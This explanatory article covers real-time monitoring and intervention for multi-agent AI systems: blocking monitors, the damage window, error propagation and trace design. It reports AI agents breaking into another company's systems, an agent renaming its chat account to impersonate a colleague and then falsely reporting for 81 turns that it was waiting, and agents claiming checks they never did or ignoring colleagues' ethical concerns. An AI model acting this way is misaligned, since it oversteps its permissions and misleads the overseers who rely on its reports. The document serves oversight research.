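# Real-time monitoring and intervention in multi-agent AI systems: what exists and what is missing

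## What are real-time monitoring and intervention?

Real-time monitoring of AI agents means judging what the agents do while they are still doing it. Intervention is any change that a person or program makes to the agents' work because of that judgement, from a short correction to a full shutdown. Power stations, hospital wards and bank fraud desks have worked this way for decades. Software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly did not need real-time monitoring, because it produced text for a person to read and a bad answer had no effect until somebody acted on it. Agents, however, act on their own. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026, OpenAI concluded in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it needs safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

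### Three agents in a shop

An agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A layer of ordinary software around the model, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the results back into text. The harness is the natural place to intervene because the model's actions pass through it.

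Suppose a small online shop sells kettles and runs three agents. The stock agent checks how many kettles are in the warehouse, the ordering agent buys more from the supplier, and the email agent tells customers when theirs will arrive. The owner gives the whole job to the ordering agent, which assigns the stock and email parts to the other two and does the buying itself. The ordering agent is therefore the orchestrator (the agent that divides up and assigns the work), and the other two are its sub-agents. A tool call is a request to do something outside the model, such as a database query or a purchase. A run is one execution of the job from start to finish. The trajectory is the ordered sequence of reasoning, messages, tool calls and results in the run, and the trace is the stored record of the trajectory, including which step caused which.

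A multi-agent system can fail even when every tool call succeeds. Suppose sixty customers are each waiting for a kettle. The warehouse database shows a 5, meaning five cases of twelve, but the stock agent reports five kettles. The ordering agent responds sensibly to that number and buys 55 more, and the email agent tells 55 customers that their kettle will be late. The shop now owns 55 surplus kettles and has misinformed most of the waiting customers.

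Reid and colleagues call this a multi-agent system, meaning one in which more than one agent operates and the agents can affect what each other does or knows, whether through messages or a shared file. The agents can all have the same design. A shop could run thirty copies of the email agent on a busy day, and each would count as an agent with its own context. Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that few organisations deliberately connect agents in this way yet. Coding is the main exception, since commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel.

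Even a simple task can produce a long trajectory. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, cite a test of Magentic-One, a system of five agents including an orchestrator. Researchers asked it which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log was 7,230 words long.

### Before, during and after a run

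Developers test agents before release by giving them prepared tasks and checking how they do. The shop's owner could have tried the agents on a hundred invented warehouses, but would have found the error only if one of those warehouses counted in cases. An owner can also set limits before a run starts, which Passi and Singh call steering. These limits might cover spending or which files an agent may open.

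Investigation after a run starts from the finished trace and can find problems that a glance at the result would miss. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, but it used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group. By luck the final numbers fell within tolerance, and the researchers noticed the substitution only when they reviewed how the agent had reached them. Software can help with such reviews. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* presents AgentRx, a tool that locates the point of failure in a run with accuracy 23.6 percentage points higher than simply prompting a language model to find it. These reviews help with the next run, but they come too late to stop what the agent did in this one.

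Real-time monitoring takes place while an agent is running, when the outcome can still change. Passi and Singh consider it harder for a human overseer than reviewing a finished run, because the person faces the same mass of records while the agent keeps adding to it. Intervention depends on this monitoring, since being able to pause an agent is of little use if the overseer can't tell when to do it.

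Confining agents to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and limiting their tools can reduce the harm they do, but *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) argues that relying on these constraints instead of monitoring assumes you can predict the failures. The shop example partly supports this. A reasonable cap of 100 kettles per order would have let the mistaken order through, but it would also have kept a worse mistake from becoming ruinous, so the owner has good reason to want both constraints and monitoring.

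### Does the agent wait for the monitor?

A monitor is a program, model or person that judges the run while it is under way. A blocking monitor must approve an action before the harness carries it out. An asynchronous monitor reviews actions while the agent continues working, so its verdict can come too late to stop them.

Blocking monitors are already in wide use. In August 2026 Anthropic made one the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code. A classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) checks each tool call and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

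OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent Codex checks less. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and went ahead without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. A "blocking" monitor therefore rules on actions before they run, but may review only some of them.

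OpenAI has also run an asynchronous monitor over the coding agents its staff use. According to AINews, it categorises each interaction and rates its severity within 30 minutes of completion, and alerts human investigators if something looks wrong. This is close to a fast investigation after the fact. In the shop, the assessment could arrive half an hour after the last email was sent. It would still be useful if the harm were ongoing, such as a leaked password that nobody has used yet.

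Asynchronous monitors can be much quicker than this. *Beyond Content Safety* (2026) describes one that runs alongside a model and checks each step of its reasoning as the model writes it. The monitor sends an interrupt at the first step it classifies as unsafe, halting the model mid-generation.

Monitors also differ in how much activity they judge at once. OpenAI has noted that many safety controls for AI assistants allow or block each action separately. No single action in the kettle run deserved to be blocked. To detect the problem, a monitor would have to compare the stock agent's figure with something else in the trajectory or with last week's deliveries.

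### What an operator can do

The interventions run from mild to severe, roughly in order of how much of the run the operator gives up.

| Intervention | What changes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The agent gets a warning or better information and carries on | A message tells the ordering agent that the warehouse counts in cases |
| Pause | Work stops for now and can resume | The purchase waits until the owner has looked at it |
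| Isolate | One agent loses its tools, its credentials or its contact with the others | The email agent can no longer reach the mail server |
| Halt | The run ends | All three agents stop |
| Roll back | The agents and the systems they changed return to an earlier state | The stock records and the agents' memory revert to this morning's copy |

Correction can be as light as a warning. In *AgentTether* (2026), the harness checks the result of each tool call and, if the agent has attempted an unexpected destructive operation, adds a warning that names the kind of action or the limit involved, but not the exact values the harness expected. The system in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) goes a little further. When a coding agent strays from its plan or goes back and forth, the monitor deletes the bad step from the agent's history and replaces it with a diagnostic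 message. Refusals can also correct an agent. Codex's reviewer gives reasons when it denies a request, and Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent then finds an acceptable route in more than half of cases. Repeated denials lead to a halt.

Pausing is harder when a system has several agents. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) examined the approval gates in common agent frameworks (the toolkits developers use to build agents) and found that a pause stops only its own branch of the work. While the shop's owner is reviewing the purchase, the email agent could be writing to customers about it.

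Rollback has a different weakness, which is that it can't undo effects outside the shop's own systems. The shop can easily restore its records if someone saved a copy, which engineers call a checkpoint. But the supplier already has the order, and the customers have already read their email. To offset these, the shop needs new actions, called compensating actions, such as cancelling the order and sending a second email to correct the first.

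### Recall and false alarms

Two numbers describe how well a monitor distinguishes bad runs or actions from harmless ones. Recall is the share of bad ones it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Both are needed because a monitor that flags everything has perfect recall but also a 100% false-alarm rate.

Anthropic measured recall by hiring 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replacing one permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a recall of 13.6%. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' recall fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Because all the planted commands were dangerous, the comparison doesn't measure how often the classifier blocks harmless ones.

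Trębacz and colleagues come closer to reporting a matched catch rate and false-alarm rate. Their reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent did more than it should, such as sending data somewhere unintended. It also approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. If all those requests were harmless, the false-alarm rate was 0.9%. That assumption is doubtful because a person's approval is fairly weak evidence that an action was safe. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and suspects that many do so by reflex.

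Most alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is low. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports a monitor that caught 71% of failures with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Suppose the shop got the same performance on 1,000 runs a day, of which 20 were bad. The monitor would catch about 14 of the bad runs, but it would also flag 5% of the 980 good ones, which is 49. The owner would get 63 alarms a day, and 49 of them would be false.

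### The damage window

However good the monitor, harm can build up until somebody or something acts on it. The damage window is the time from the first bad action until the agents stop, and it has three parts:

damage window = time to detect + time to decide + time to stop

The number of actions the agents take during the window equals its length multiplied by the number of agents and the rate at which each one acts. If detection takes six minutes, the decision takes three and stopping the agents takes one, the window is 10 minutes. In that time, 50 agents that each make 4 tool calls a minute would make 50 × 4 × 10 = 2,000 calls.

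Real figures for the three parts differ greatly. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone noticed. At the pace of the example, that is 24,000 actions. For deciding, OpenAI now expects staff who receive one of its most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, which allows up to 6,000 actions. For stopping, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, gives 35 seconds from the order until a research job's model output ends, or about 117 actions. These figures come from different systems and should not be added together, but they suggest that stopping agents faster helps little if the operator takes half an hour to decide. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the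 wait for a human decision.

The formula counts actions, which are only a rough measure of harm. Most of the 2,000 actions might be harmless database queries, or the first might delete the customer list. The formula also assumes a constant number of agents, but an orchestrator may keep starting new ones. A blocking monitor reduces the window to zero for each bad action it catches, but it delays every action it checks and leaves the window unchanged for bad actions it misses.

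### Which agents need it most

How long a window an operator can tolerate depends on what the agents can do. The best-known attempt to spell this out is *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI published in September 2025 with thirteen authors from companies, universities and civil society. The paper defines real-time failure detection as the use of automated monitoring systems that track an agent's behaviour as it unfolds, flag anomalies, and either halt execution or escalate to human oversight. This definition is narrower than the range of interventions above because it leaves out undoing actions and the small corrections that coding agents now receive all the time.

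The paper focuses mainly on agents at levels 3 to 5 on a scale of how much influence an agent has over its digital environment. These agents act on their own across several steps, and their errors compound. Three factors call for more monitoring. The first is high stakes, such as when an agent handles sensitive data, works in a regulated field or can alter critical code. The second is irreversibility, as with payments, deleted data and sent messages. The third is the agent's affordances, meaning what its design enables it to do. An agent that picks and combines its own tools and remembers earlier sessions needs closer monitoring than one with a fixed workflow, because its failures are more likely to be subtle or to cascade. Since no single control catches everything, the paper recommends checks before actions, during execution and across steps.

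They warn that monitoring agents can cost about as much as running them, which is already expensive, and that a badly calibrated monitor may overwhelm its operators or miss important failures. A year later, OpenAI estimated that its own monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, with wide variation between workloads. That is far less than double the total, but still a lot for simple tasks such as summarising meeting notes.

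The shop example shows a problem with applying the test to each agent separately. The ordering agent spends money and the email agent sends messages. These actions are irreversible, so both agents should have a blocking monitor. The stock agent only reads a number from a database, so it would come last for monitoring if rated alone, even though the mistake began there.

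## Why is watching many agents harder than checking one?

In the kettle order, the stock agent reported five cases as five kettles, and the ordering agent accepted that figure. A monitor that judges each agent separately does not check this handoff. Much of the extra difficulty of monitoring a multi-agent system comes from such handoffs, although some of it also appears in long runs by a single agent.

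### Harmless steps that add up to harm

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where a code repository was, then copy it and start a server. The agent had administrator rights in the company chat. Instead of searching for Alex, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

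Administrators do rename accounts, and office workers routinely ask a colleague a question and wait for the answer. To flag any of these steps, a monitor would need information about the task and the earlier steps. It would also have to identify, among 98 actions, the two that changed anything outside the agent (the renaming and the misdirected message).

Splitting the steps between agents makes this worse, because one agent may take a harmful step while only another has the information that shows it is harmful. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Beyond Single-Agent Alignment*, imagine a company with a secret project called Titan. The research department's agent notes in an internal log that it has fixed a bug in the Titan module. The marketing agent, whose job is to keep customers informed, reads the log and announces the fix in an email to all customers. Only the research department's records show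 that the project's name is confidential.

Wu and Gong prove that no monitor confined to one agent's information can reliably catch such a violation. Any harmful sequence can be paired with a harmless one that looks identical from the marketing agent's side, such as one in which Titan is a public product. The monitor receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same verdict, which is wrong in one of them. The result follows almost directly from how they define the violation, since they require every step to pass its local check. It is still useful to builders because it implies that the monitor needs the missing fact, and that a more capable model without it won't help.

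Searching for the secret name doesn't solve the problem either, because an agent may summarise the Titan bug fix as "recent stability improvements", which removes the link to the secret project from the text. Wu and Gong also tested eight models in workflows like this, and all of them broke the company's policies, at rates between 14% and 98%. They built such traps into the scenarios, so the rates don't measure how often this happens in real companies.

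Dividing a task among agents can also remove a constraint that a single agent would have taken into account. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams that used the same model. Each task had a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. One task was to build a system to recommend the news articles that would draw the most views, from a collection that included fake news. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones.

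The transcripts suggest why. Agents with narrow jobs, such as making a financial projection, did their part without considering whether the whole project was ethical. Some ignored colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped emailing those colleagues. Review didn't reliably help. In one news run, an agent approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation, even though the reviewer had written a more balanced algorithm itself.

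With the newer Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly closed on the consulting tasks and a hospital task, but it stayed the same size on the news task. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tried showed no consistent gap. The weakness may therefore be specific to certain models in certain settings, and later models may have less of it. But an operator who has tested one agent still can't assume that a team of them will behave the same way.

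### Errors that other agents take as fact

Ordinary software usually rejects a damaged message, but an agent may accept it as plausible and carry on. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran multi-agent systems more than 29,000 times, mostly with one message deliberately damaged, delayed or withheld. Among 8,335 failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble. The share was 76.2% when part of the content was missing but the message was still well formed. It was zero when the final handoff of evidence never arrived, because software can easily detect that an expected message is missing.

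Once an agent has accepted a false claim, the claim can spread much as an infection does. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in rounds. Let s be the probability that an agent holds the claim, and let s₁ to sₖ be the same probability for each of the k agents whose output it reads. Then:

f = 1 − (1 − βs₁)(1 − βs₂) … (1 − βsₖ)

s in the next round = (1 − δ)s + (1 − s)f

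Here β is the chance that one agent holding the claim passes it to a reader in a round, f is the chance that at least one of the agents holding the claim passes it to that reader, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it. Suppose β is 0.37 and an agent reads three others that all hold the claim. The chance that none of them passes it on is 0.63³, or 25%, so the agent has a 75% chance of adopting the claim in that round.

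Xie and colleagues fitted the model to four layouts of agents. β ranged from 0.37, where all agents talked to one another, to 0.92 in a layered chain. The values of δ are more worrying. They never exceeded 0.025, which means agents almost never gave up the false claim by themselves. By the end, between 82% and 100% of agents held the claim, depending on the layout.

The model also predicts that a claim held by few agents tends to spread if βρ > δ, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its connections feed back into one another. If ten agents all read each other, ρ is 9, and with β at 0.37, βρ is 3.33, more than a hundred times the highest fitted δ. This condition can serve as a warning sign, but in a strictly one-way pipeline ρ is 0, so it gives no warning even though an error can still travel from the first agent to the last.

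Repetition makes the error harder to notice. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) warns against treating agreement between agents as evidence of correctness. If the ordering agent had asked the email agent to confirm the stock, and the email agent had read the same message, it would also have answered five. Later agents may also skip the check. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which the later agents committed to a confident probability without verifying that the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

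*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that agents may not change their final answer even after receiving a correction or new evidence during a discussion.

A central check greatly reduces errors but still lets many through. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 260 configurations of agents. By its measure, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, and 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked them first.

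### Nobody sees the whole system

*Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes each agent's own state from the state of the whole system, which includes task progress, shared results, agent availability and failures so far. No agent automatically holds the system's state. The orchestrator comes closest, but it depends on messages, and Kim and colleagues point out that agents lose information when they compress what they know into a message. The shop's ordering agent, for example, received "five kettles" and could not have recovered the word "cases" from it.

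Sometimes the cause of a failure lies outside every agent. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 public records of failed runs by Magentic-One, the five-agent system with the 90-message conversation. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had stopped the orchestrator with an error. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the records had blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25. They had the complete trace and plenty of time and still missed a fault in the harness, so a monitor that reads only the agents' messages would have little chance of catching it.

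The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of agents. There are n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs among n agents, so 3 agents have 3 pairs, 10 have 45 and 1,000 have 499,500. An operator can reduce the number of connections by sending every message through one agent, the orchestrator, which leaves 9 connections for 10 agents and 999 for 1,000. But a mistaken orchestrator can then mislead all the other agents. In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, the false claim reached all the agents only in the centralised layout.

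The formula counts only pairs that could exchange messages, but agents also affect one another through files, databases and services. If the shop runs 30 email agents on a busy day, all 30 may edit the same customer list even though none of them needs to message another. One could mark a customer as informed before another has sent the email. Agents have even built a message board that nobody had planned. An operator who lists the channels in advance will probably miss some.

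### What counts as correct?

A monitor has to compare a run with some idea of what is normal. A bank's fraud desk knows roughly what a normal card payment looks like, but two good runs of the same agent task can take quite different routes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, found that faulty runs often finish without any hard error. It also found that several language models disagreed about what had failed, even when given the same final response and the same correct answer.

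Even whether a run succeeded depends on how success is defined. Zhou and colleagues counted one run as a failure, although its final answer matched the expected one, because three required pieces of evidence had disappeared from a message along the way. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that when agents work for different people, the same act can serve one person faithfully and fail another.

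Researchers have had more success describing what goes wrong. The usual reference is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. For its first version, six expert annotators studied seven popular frameworks on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 failure modes in three categories.

| Category | Modes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 5 | An agent disobeys the task description, repeats steps or doesn't know when to stop |
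| Misalignment between agents | 6 | An agent withholds information, ignores another's input or fails to ask for clarification |
| Task verification | 3 | An agent stops too early, skips a check or checks wrongly |

The annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to Wang and colleagues, three annotators measured this on only 15 of 150 traces, and a language model labelled the later dataset of 1,642.

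MAST gave the field a shared vocabulary for failures, but its labels describe symptoms rather than causes. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 failed runs and found five kinds of cause. In 16 runs an agent had made something up, in another 16 it had made a wrong decision, and in 6 a handoff had garbled the task. Each kind would have required a different check, so someone designing a monitor can't choose the right check from the label alone.

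### Ninety-five failed runs

To find out where such failures begin, Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs from two public collections: 29 by Magentic-One, 59 by teams that a system called CaptainAgent had assembled, and 7 from the MAST researchers' traces. Claude, a language model, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each trace in full and filled in 38 fields, which covered the earliest fault that led to the failure, any evidence against it, who flagged it and what happened next. Any field that named a step had to cite a specific place in the trace so that a reader could check it.

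In the 88 runs from Magentic-One and CaptainAgent, the median fault came 18% of the way through the run, and the failing output appeared another two thirds of a run after that. Across all 95 runs, 34 faults began while an agent was carrying out an action and 24 while it was planning. Another 13 were present from the start, mostly because a manager had given its team a garbled task or a different one. In 40 runs, the agent had adequate information but still made a wrong decision. In 25, it stated a fact it had never obtained or claimed a check it had never done.

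The delay between fault and failure leaves time for a real-time monitor to intervene, and evidence that could have triggered an alarm was often available. In 68 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the failure. Agents acted on that evidence in only 7 of those runs. In 41, the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

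An agent, tool or verifier flagged a deviation in 29 runs, or 31%. The flag came from the erring agent or its orchestrator in 17 of these runs, from a tool or verifier in 9, and from another agent in only 3. Agents responded in 34 runs, so at least five responses came without a flag. The agents usually replanned or tried again. Four responses removed part of the fault, and none removed all of it. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind the fault, so the same problem returned in a different form.

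This last result is weaker than it looks because the sample contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed a fault and repaired it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. So the study can't show how often agents repair their own mistakes or how often a monitor would raise false alarms. Successful runs may also contain many harmless contradictions, and a monitor that raised an alarm at each one could be unusable.

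The annotation is weakened by the lack of agreement figures between human annotators, which Wang and colleagues do not report. As a partial check, they compare the earliest fault Claude identified in each of the 88 runs with the decisive mistake people had already marked. Claude chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. An earlier step is plausible because the decisive mistake often follows from an assumption already in the plan. But a reader who knows that the run failed and looks for the first thing to blame might also choose an earlier step.

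The study offers almost no evidence about irreversible harm, because its tasks were mostly questions and programming exercises in sandboxes, and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. Claude also judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have reached 70 of the 95 failures, but nobody reran the agents with such a reviewer.

### Can a simpler system avoid the problem?

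Many developers would reply that their agents never have this much freedom. In a fixed workflow, the developer decides in advance which agent acts when and what it hands over, so there are few paths to monitor and each is predictable. Narrow permissions limit what a mistake can affect. This is a good answer for much of what companies run today. Wang and colleagues cite a survey of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, which is few enough for a person to read. A form that required the stock agent to state its units could have prevented the shop's surplus. Narrower permissions wouldn't have helped, because the stock agent only ever read a number.

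The drawback of a fixed workflow is that it handles surprises badly. Zhou and colleagues withheld information from agents in the middle of website administration tasks. In 82 of 110 runs with one of the models, the agents fetched another table from the site, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. If the workflow had allowed only one lookup, the 74 successful runs would have failed too.

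A single path is also fragile. Across all the faults, pipelines with one route for the evidence completed about 3% of tasks, compared with 53% for a layout with a second route to the final agent. Zhou and colleagues built the second route to carry the same evidence, and almost all of the gain came from faults at the handoff it bypassed. Still, an operator who removes paths to make monitoring easier may also be removing a backup route for the evidence.

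Narrow permissions also have drawbacks. Someone has to write the rules, and Wang and colleagues warn that they can block legitimate actions or make a task impossible when the next step depends on what the agent finds. A developer could go further and use a single agent. This is clearly better for step-by-step planning tasks, where every multi-agent layout that Kim and colleagues tried did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent. But on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, the developer would give up an 80.8% improvement from using multiple agents.

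Making a system simpler also doesn't supply a missing fact. A pipeline that passes engineering logs to a marketing agent, which is only allowed to email customers, is about as fixed and narrow as a multi-agent system can be, yet it would still have leaked the name Titan.

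## What has to be recorded before agents can be monitored?

A monitor can compare the purchase of 55 kettles with the stock count behind it only if the system has recorded both, and recorded that the count led to the purchase. Ordinary software logs often omit that connection because programmers write them mainly to find out why a program crashed or ran slowly, and the kettle run did not crash.

### What belongs in a trace

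A usable trace records eight pieces of information about each step. The table lists them for the purchase, with an example of how a monitor could use each.

| Field | In the purchase | Use to a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Ordering agent, version 3 | Find the agent to pause |
| Delegation | The owner assigned the job "fill the 60 waiting orders" | Find the other agents working on the same job |
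| Permissions | Up to 100 kettles per order | Check that the order is within the limit |
| Message | The stock agent's reply, "five kettles" | Compare the order with what the agent had read |
| Tool call and arguments | Place an order, kettles, quantity 55 | Judge the action before or after it happens |
| Result | The supplier accepts | Know whether there is something to undo |
| Time | 09:05:12 to 09:05:14 | Put steps in order and notice sudden bursts |
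| Causing step | The stock agent's reply at 09:04 | Follow a wrong figure back to its origin |

A log needs to record who assigned the work and, separately, which step prompted the agent to act. For example, an owner might assign a purchase, but a stock agent's reply might determine its size.

Suppose the shop also has a weekly restocking job, which uses the same three agents and the same account with the supplier. One morning both jobs run at nine, and the owner notices an unexpected order for 55 kettles. If the order came from the job that fills waiting orders, the stock count was probably wrong. If it came from the restocking job, the count may be fine and somebody may have set the reserve too high. The log shows which agent placed the order, but that agent worked on both jobs, so the owner can't trace the order to a job or to the person who asked for it, even though every line in the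 log is accurate.

The gap matters even more while the agents are running. The owner wants to stop the faulty job before the email agent writes to more customers, but must either guess which job that is or pause both. Fixing this takes fairly little work. The harness can attach a job number and the delegating agent's identity to every message and tool call, so that each action can be traced back through the delegating agent to the owner.

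Many real systems lack these fields. Siddhant Khare, a developer who blogs about agents, observes that most agent frameworks don't log permission checks, so nobody can later tell whether an agent was allowed to open a file. *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (Duraphe, 2026) finds a similar problem in the Model Context Protocol, the usual standard for connecting agents to tools and data. The protocol improves access control but has no built-in standard for tracing or logging, so a company that relies on it has to add its own record of who authorised what.

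### Following a run with spans

Engineers already have a method for following one request through many programs, which they call distributed tracing. It descends from Dapper, a system that Google described in 2010. The basic unit is the span, a record of one timed step. Each span has a start time, an end time, some labels and the number of its parent, which is the step that started it. All the spans in a run share one trace number. The kettle run would produce 60 spans:

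| Span | Parent | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | The ordering agent works on the job |
| 2 | 1 | The stock agent checks the stock |
| 3 | 2 | A database query returns 5 |
| 4 | 1 | The ordering agent buys 55 kettles |
| 5 | 1 | The email agent informs customers |
| 6 to 60 | 5 | The mail server sends 55 emails |

Parent numbers supply much of the missing delegation record. A program can follow them from any of the emails to span 5 and then to span 1, which identifies the job. But following them from the purchase never leads to the database query, because spans 2 and 4 are separate branches under span 1. A parent number records which step started another, but not which results an agent relied on. A person can guess the connection from six lines, but a monitor reading thousands of spans needs an explicit link from the purchase to the stock agent's reply.

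*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), which compares agent software with older operating systems, likewise notes that spans leave out where an agent's reasoning came from and how fresh its remembered facts were. An out-of-date memory at step 3 may show up as a failure only at step 18. The paper also points out that a web service's standard success code is no evidence that an agent's answer is correct. All 60 spans in the kettle run would carry a success code.

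Harnesses also have to pass parent numbers between machines. When the ordering agent messages the stock agent, its harness must attach the trace number and the number of the current span, so that the stock agent's harness can record that span as the parent. Otherwise, each machine starts a new trace. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a working five-agent system with this weakness. Each agent records its model calls and tool calls in its own log, so the developers can connect a wrong answer to the call that produced it, but they have to join several logs to follow one request. Attaching the trace and span numbers to the agents' messages would remove that work.

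### A common format, still unfinished

A monitor also has to interpret the fields in each record. If one framework labels the agent field "name" and another labels it "assistant", somebody has to write a translation for each. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats are common in ordinary software, is working on shared names for agent records. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover steps such as creating an agent, invoking it and executing a tool. The span (the record of a single step) for an invocation has fields for the agent's identifier, name and version, and for the conversation the invocation belongs to.

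Only a small part of this information is mandatory under the conventions. Each invocation must name the operation and the model provider, but most details about the agent are required only when available. The chat history is optional, and developers have to switch it on. The fields for creating an agent cover its description, model and instructions, but none records what the agent may do or on whose behalf it acts. A trace can therefore comply with the conventions and still lack half the fields in the table for the purchase.

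Microsoft has contributed fields for the arguments and results of tool calls, which would hold the 55 and the supplier's reply. Other parts have changed quickly. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in every release from version 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model provider, and version 1.41 added a span for invoking a whole workflow. After the renaming, a monitor that searched for the old name would have found nothing in new records, and its output would have looked the same as if there were nothing to report.

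In June 2026 the OpenTelemetry project moved its GenAI conventions to their own repository so that they could develop separately. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that they were still marked "Development" and that the repository had no official release by 21 August. Developers can reasonably adopt the conventions now, because shared names already save translation work, but they should record which version each agent uses.

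A format only helps if the framework writes the record. Partnership on AI's report *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* finds that today's agent frameworks don't consistently produce the records companies need for monitoring. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) identifies eight gaps in Agentverse, a platform that hosts agents, including no tracing across agents, no searchable history and no alerts about unexpected behaviour. Developers have to request the latest log lines repeatedly, and older lines drop out. If a developer's program checks the log every five minutes, a bad action can go unseen for five minutes. In the earlier example, where 50 agents each make 4 calls a minute, that delay can add as many as 1,000 calls to the damage window.

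Specialised products such as LangSmith and Langfuse record tool calls, model inputs and timings much better. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges this but argues that their records of reasoning follow no common structure, so an operator can't easily compare thousands of runs. It likens the records to addresses kept as free-text notes instead of in separate columns for city, state and zip code. A monitor can use a language model to read these records, but it can't simply count how many agents relied on a stock figure older than a day.

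### Why the logs don't add up

Even complete logs can misrepresent the whole system when they come from separate machines, because the machines' clocks may differ. If the stock agent's clock runs three seconds fast, its reply may appear to come after the purchase it caused. Messages also take time to arrive, so a monitor that asks each agent for its current state receives answers from slightly different moments.

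Suppose the shop's agents share a spending allowance of £600. The ordering agent holds £400, and the stock agent and email agent hold £100 each. They can transfer money to one another, and a monitor checks that the total is still £600. The ordering agent transfers £50 to the email agent. If the monitor reads the ordering agent's balance before the transfer and the email agent's balance after it, the total is £400 + £100 + £150 = £650. If it reads both balances while the money is in transit, the total is £350 + £100 + £100 = £550. Each balance was correct when the monitor read it, but either total would set off a false alarm.

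K. Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published the classic solution in 1985, in *Distributed Snapshots*. Their method needs no shared clock and doesn't stop the work. One participant saves its state and then sends a message called a marker to each of the others. On receiving its first marker, a participant saves its state and sends markers to everyone it can message, before sending anything else. After saving its state, each participant also saves the ordinary messages that arrive on each channel until that channel's marker arrives, because those messages were in transit. The snapshot is complete when a marker has arrived on every channel.

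In the shop, the harnesses would handle the markers and the language models would never see them. A snapshot could go like this:

| Step | What happens | What the snapshot gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ordering agent's harness saves its balance and sends two markers | Ordering agent: £400 |
| 2 | The ordering agent transfers £50 to the email agent | Nothing |
| 3 | The stock agent, which has no marker yet, transfers £30 to the ordering agent | Nothing yet |
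| 4 | A marker reaches the stock agent, whose harness saves its balance and sends two markers | Stock agent: £70 |
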